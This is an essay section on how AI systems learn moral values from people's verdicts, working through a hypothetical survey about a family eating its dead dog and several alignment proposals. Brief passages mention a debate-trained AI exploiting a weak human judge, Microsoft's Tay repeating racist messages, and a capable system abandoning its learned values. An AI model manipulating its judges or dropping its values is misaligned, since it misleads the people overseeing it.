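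### Why the quality of the verdicts matters

Value learning means training an AI system to infer what people value from data such as their judgments. In a simple example from *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths had people rate how moral various actions were. A simulated agent then made 1,000 choices, picking from ten actions each time, and received a reward close to people's rating of the action it chose. Agents learned faster and chose fewer low-rated actions when they grouped actions much as people did.

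This experiment defines people's ratings as correct, so it could not have revealed a mistake in them. That does no harm if intuitions respond to reasons. A low rating for stealing sweets would then be evidence that something is wrong with stealing them, and the agent could apply the lesson to similar acts. But if people gave the low rating for no good reason, the agent would apply their mistake to similar acts just as efficiently.

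Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment shows why mistakes in moral ratings may not cancel out, even when many people contribute. Dan, who had done nothing wrong, got 2.7 points for wrongness from readers whose story lacked the word they had been hypnotised to feel disgust at, and 14.0 from those whose story contained it. Suppose a company trained a model on all these ratings, with equal numbers from the "often" and "take" groups. Both versions of the story would average about 8.4 points, so neither word would look suspicious. But the model would learn that organising discussions is about three times as wrong as undisturbed readers thought. Doubling the number of hypnotised readers would make this false result look more certain.

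A learner that fits such verdicts perfectly therefore copies whatever bias they share. If it also fits each person's individual answers, it copies their random errors too. This is a fault when somebody uses the system to decide what to do, but not when the system is only meant to predict what people will say. Jiang and colleagues did not claim that the verdicts they collected were correct.

Copying people is sometimes the right aim. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that many social norms are arbitrary and that people follow some of them without being able to state them, such as how close to stand in conversation. A robot waiter only needs to learn where people expect it to stand, because the custom itself is the reason to stand there. But custom can't justify slavery, and a machine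 that learned only from people's verdicts couldn't tell whether custom was enough to justify the norm it was learning.

### A hundred verdicts on a dead dog

Under the three accounts of what makes an intuition rational, a machine should learn different things from the same verdicts. Suppose researchers tell 100 people about a family whose dog was killed by a car. The family cooks and eats the dog, nobody falls ill, and nobody else finds out. Eighty people say this was wrong and 20 say it was acceptable. A machine that simply copied their verdicts would give "wrong" a probability of 80 per cent.

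If what matters is how reliably people track moral reasons, the machine should give more weight to reliable people. Suppose the 80 who condemned the family are right about such questions 55 per cent of the time, and the other 20 are right 75 per cent of the time. If they all judged independently, each verdict of "wrong" multiplies the odds that the act was wrong by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each verdict of "acceptable" multiplies the odds that it was acceptable by 75/25, or 3. Starting from even odds, the 20 outweigh the 80, and the odds are about 370 to 1 that the act was acceptable. But if the 80 are right 60 per cent of the time, the odds are about 35,000 to 1 that it was wrong.

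So the argument depends on whether a group of people is right 55 or 60 per cent of the time, which nobody can measure because of the calibration problem. The 80 probably did not judge independently either. If they all picked up their disgust from the same culture, their verdicts might be little better evidence than one.

If responding to reasons is what matters, researchers should change the story and ask again. In one version, a vet tests the meat before the family eats it, so they know it is safe. In another, the dog is a stray they have never met. A third leaves out a bloody description of the butchering. Suppose that, of the 80, 30 change their minds only when the vet has tested the meat, 25 only when the dog is a stray, and 25 only when the bloody description is left out. Suppose also that, of the 20 who accepted the act, 15 object when the family tortures the dog, while five tick "acceptable"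 whatever the story, perhaps because they want to finish.

The machine should discard the 25 verdicts that depended on the blood and the five that depended on nothing. Of the remaining 70 people, 55 condemn the original act, but only 25 condemn it once the meat is known to be safe. Most of them therefore accept an act that a machine trained only on the original verdicts would probably still label wrong. The machine also learns why the verdict changes, which helps it judge new cases, such as a family that eats wild mushrooms without checking them.

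If it matters how people came by their intuitions, researchers should ask about their past. Suppose 50 of the 80 grew up among people who found the idea disgusting and never discussed it, while 30 had thought about what people owe to animals that trust them. Of the other 20, eight grew up where people eat dogs without discussing it, and 12 had thought about the question. A machine that used only the considered verdicts would have 30 against 12.

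| What the machine does | Verdicts it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies everyone | 100 | 80 per cent condemn |
| Weights by reliability (condemners right 55 per cent of the time) | 100 | 370 to 1 that the act is acceptable |
| Weights by reliability (condemners right 60 per cent of the time) | 100 | 35,000 to 1 that the act is wrong |
| Keeps verdicts that respond to reasons, original story | 70 | 79 per cent condemn |
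| Keeps verdicts that respond to reasons, meat known to be safe | 70 | 36 per cent condemn |
| Keeps verdicts that people formed by thinking | 42 | 71 per cent condemn |

Looking at how people formed their views has problems too, because they may misremember, and their reasoning may not apply to the case. An argument against factory farming, for example, has little to do with a dog that died in an accident. It would also be unfair to discard every intuition formed without reasoning, since Huck's sympathy for Jim was one.

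Changing the story seems the most practical method, because it requires no answer key and does not rely on people's memories. But researchers still have to decide which changes to try and whether the dog's place in the family is a good reason to condemn eating it. The method also takes a lot of work, since three further questions for each of Delphi's 1.7 million verdicts would mean collecting another 5.1 million answers.

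### Getting better verdicts from people

One alternative is to help people judge better before the machine learns from them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect direct questions to produce mostly fast judgments, with the biases those carry. They suggest asking people what they prefer in light of an argument. Ideally, a machine would learn the answers people would give if they knew all the relevant facts, had unlimited time to think and had learned to avoid their biases.

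Irving and Askell propose to approximate this through debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one system recommends Bali for a holiday, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can still follow the argument. In a debate about the dog, one system might mention the risk of illness and the other the vet's test. The debate could bring out reasons that researchers had not thought of varying.

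The main difficulty is the quality of the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse, because a system trained to win will exploit a bad judge's weaknesses. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in computer science, and a layperson who had misunderstood the question believed the expert who was lying. The interviews about Julie and Mark are also discouraging, because a machine that learned from the answers the students gave straight after the devil's advocate spoke would have missed reasons that they later said they should not have withdrawn.

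When Irving and Askell wrote, AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language, so they proposed experiments with human debaters. Modern systems argue fluently, which makes good judges more important. Irving and Askell suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, but someone who spots lies about physics well may not be good at judging moral arguments. They also hope that an uncertain system can usually fall back on doing nothing. Given the bias that Cheung and colleagues found, developers should check that a system that does nothing is really uncertain.

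In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) propose keeping the fast judgments but collecting them under better conditions. They want researchers to look for intuitions that people hold with confidence, because these tend to be stable, and to reduce known biases. For example, researchers could warn people that the wording of a problem may affect their answer, or show them pictures of admired Black Americans before asking questions where racial prejudice might matter. Ethicists would then look for reasons that support these intuitions. If two conflicting intuitions both survived, politicians and the public would have to find a compromise.

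An advantage of this plan is that people don't have to be good at arguing. Cecchini and colleagues accept that a person's intuition can respond to a reason the person cannot state, and they leave it to others to find that reason. The plan also needs only a temporary reduction in bias, so it matters little that the effects of methods for reducing bias wear off within days. But Forscher and colleagues found that even the immediate effects were often small.

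A more serious problem is that confidence and stability do not show that an intuition is good, since slaveholders were confident for centuries that slavery was acceptable. Researchers also need moral standards to recognize a bias before they can remove it. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that critics may call this circular, but reply that any method has to assume some basic norms, such as respect for human dignity, and that liberal democracies already share these. This reply is fair where people do share the norms, but it helps less with the family's dog, since people who value dignity can disagree about whether a dead pet has any.

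### Checking the verdicts against something else

If researchers need moral standards to select the verdicts, perhaps they should teach the machine those standards directly. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no number of observations about what people do or think can show what anyone ought to do. In 1838, Pennsylvania denied Black men the vote after a constitutional convention had backed the change by 77 votes to 45. A machine that learned from those votes would have learned what most delegates supported, but not whether it was just. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in much this way, and when they sent it racist messages, it sent similar ones back.

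Adding the principle that machines ought to have our values does not help. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that people do not want to adopt all the values they see in others, so they can hardly want machines to do so. They also discuss a system that learned from the intuitions of professional ethicists, but choosing better teachers raises the same question of which values to adopt. To know whether ethicists' intuitions are better than other people's, we would need an independent standard, and we could then give the machine that standard.

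In Kim and colleagues' own proposal, principles determine what must be true for an act to be permissible, and observations help to establish whether it is true. One principle says that a plan is permissible only if the person can rationally believe that it would still work if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Suppose a man plans to steal a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole whenever these reasons applied, shops would guard their watches and he could not get away with it, so his plan fails the test. A machine could use a survey to estimate how shops would react, but it would not ask people whether stealing is wrong. Two further principles require people to respect each other's autonomy and to maximise utility.

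Their test of whether everyone could do the same does not depend on the 80 verdicts against the family that ate its dog. The act passes because any family with a dead dog and safe meat could eat the dog without defeating its own plan. The verdicts might still matter as facts about how people react, for instance if the neighbours would be distressed to find out.

But principles also need support, and they are hard to apply without intuitions. Suppose a woman swims at seven because she wants a quiet swim and the pool is quiet then. If everyone with these reasons came at seven, the pool would be crowded, so her plan seems to fail just as the thief's did. We could describe her reasons differently so that the plan passes, but we look for another description because we are already sure that nothing is wrong with swimming early. This is much like the generality problem for reliabilists. A principle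 that nobody checks against cases can also go badly wrong, as Ron's did.

Dale and Saad point out that if an evolutionary debunking argument succeeds, a machine that learns the debunked values perfectly has learned the wrong thing. This doubt affects both principles and verdicts, and how much it matters depends on how many values the argument debunks. Natural selection presumably favoured people who felt disgust at dead animals, since those who didn't feel it fell ill from rotten meat. If this disgust explains the 25 verdicts that depended on the bloody description, a limited debunking argument would give researchers another reason to discard them and keep the rest.

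An argument that debunked all our values would leave us none to teach a machine. Dale and Saad argue that developers couldn't avoid this problem by telling the machine to follow whatever moral theory is true, because that instruction also rests on a value judgment, so the argument would apply to it too. They also warn that a capable AI system might accept a debunking argument, sound or not, and abandon the values it had learned.

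Dale and Saad think that even a doubtful argument should affect how confident developers are in the values they choose, though they do not claim that these arguments succeed. If an argument debunks some values, developers could correct them, rely on others, or use the system only where the doubtful values make no difference. But to identify the doubtful values, developers have to trust some of their other moral beliefs, which natural selection may also have shaped.

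Because of this uncertainty, Dale and Saad favour a kind of moral parliament, in which delegates for rival sets of values share the decisions. This would prevent a single mistaken theory from controlling a powerful system. But somebody has to decide how many seats each view gets. If the seats depend on how many people hold a view, those who condemned the family get 80 out of 100, whatever their reasons. If the seats depend on how well reasons support each view, somebody has to assess those reasons before allocating the seats.
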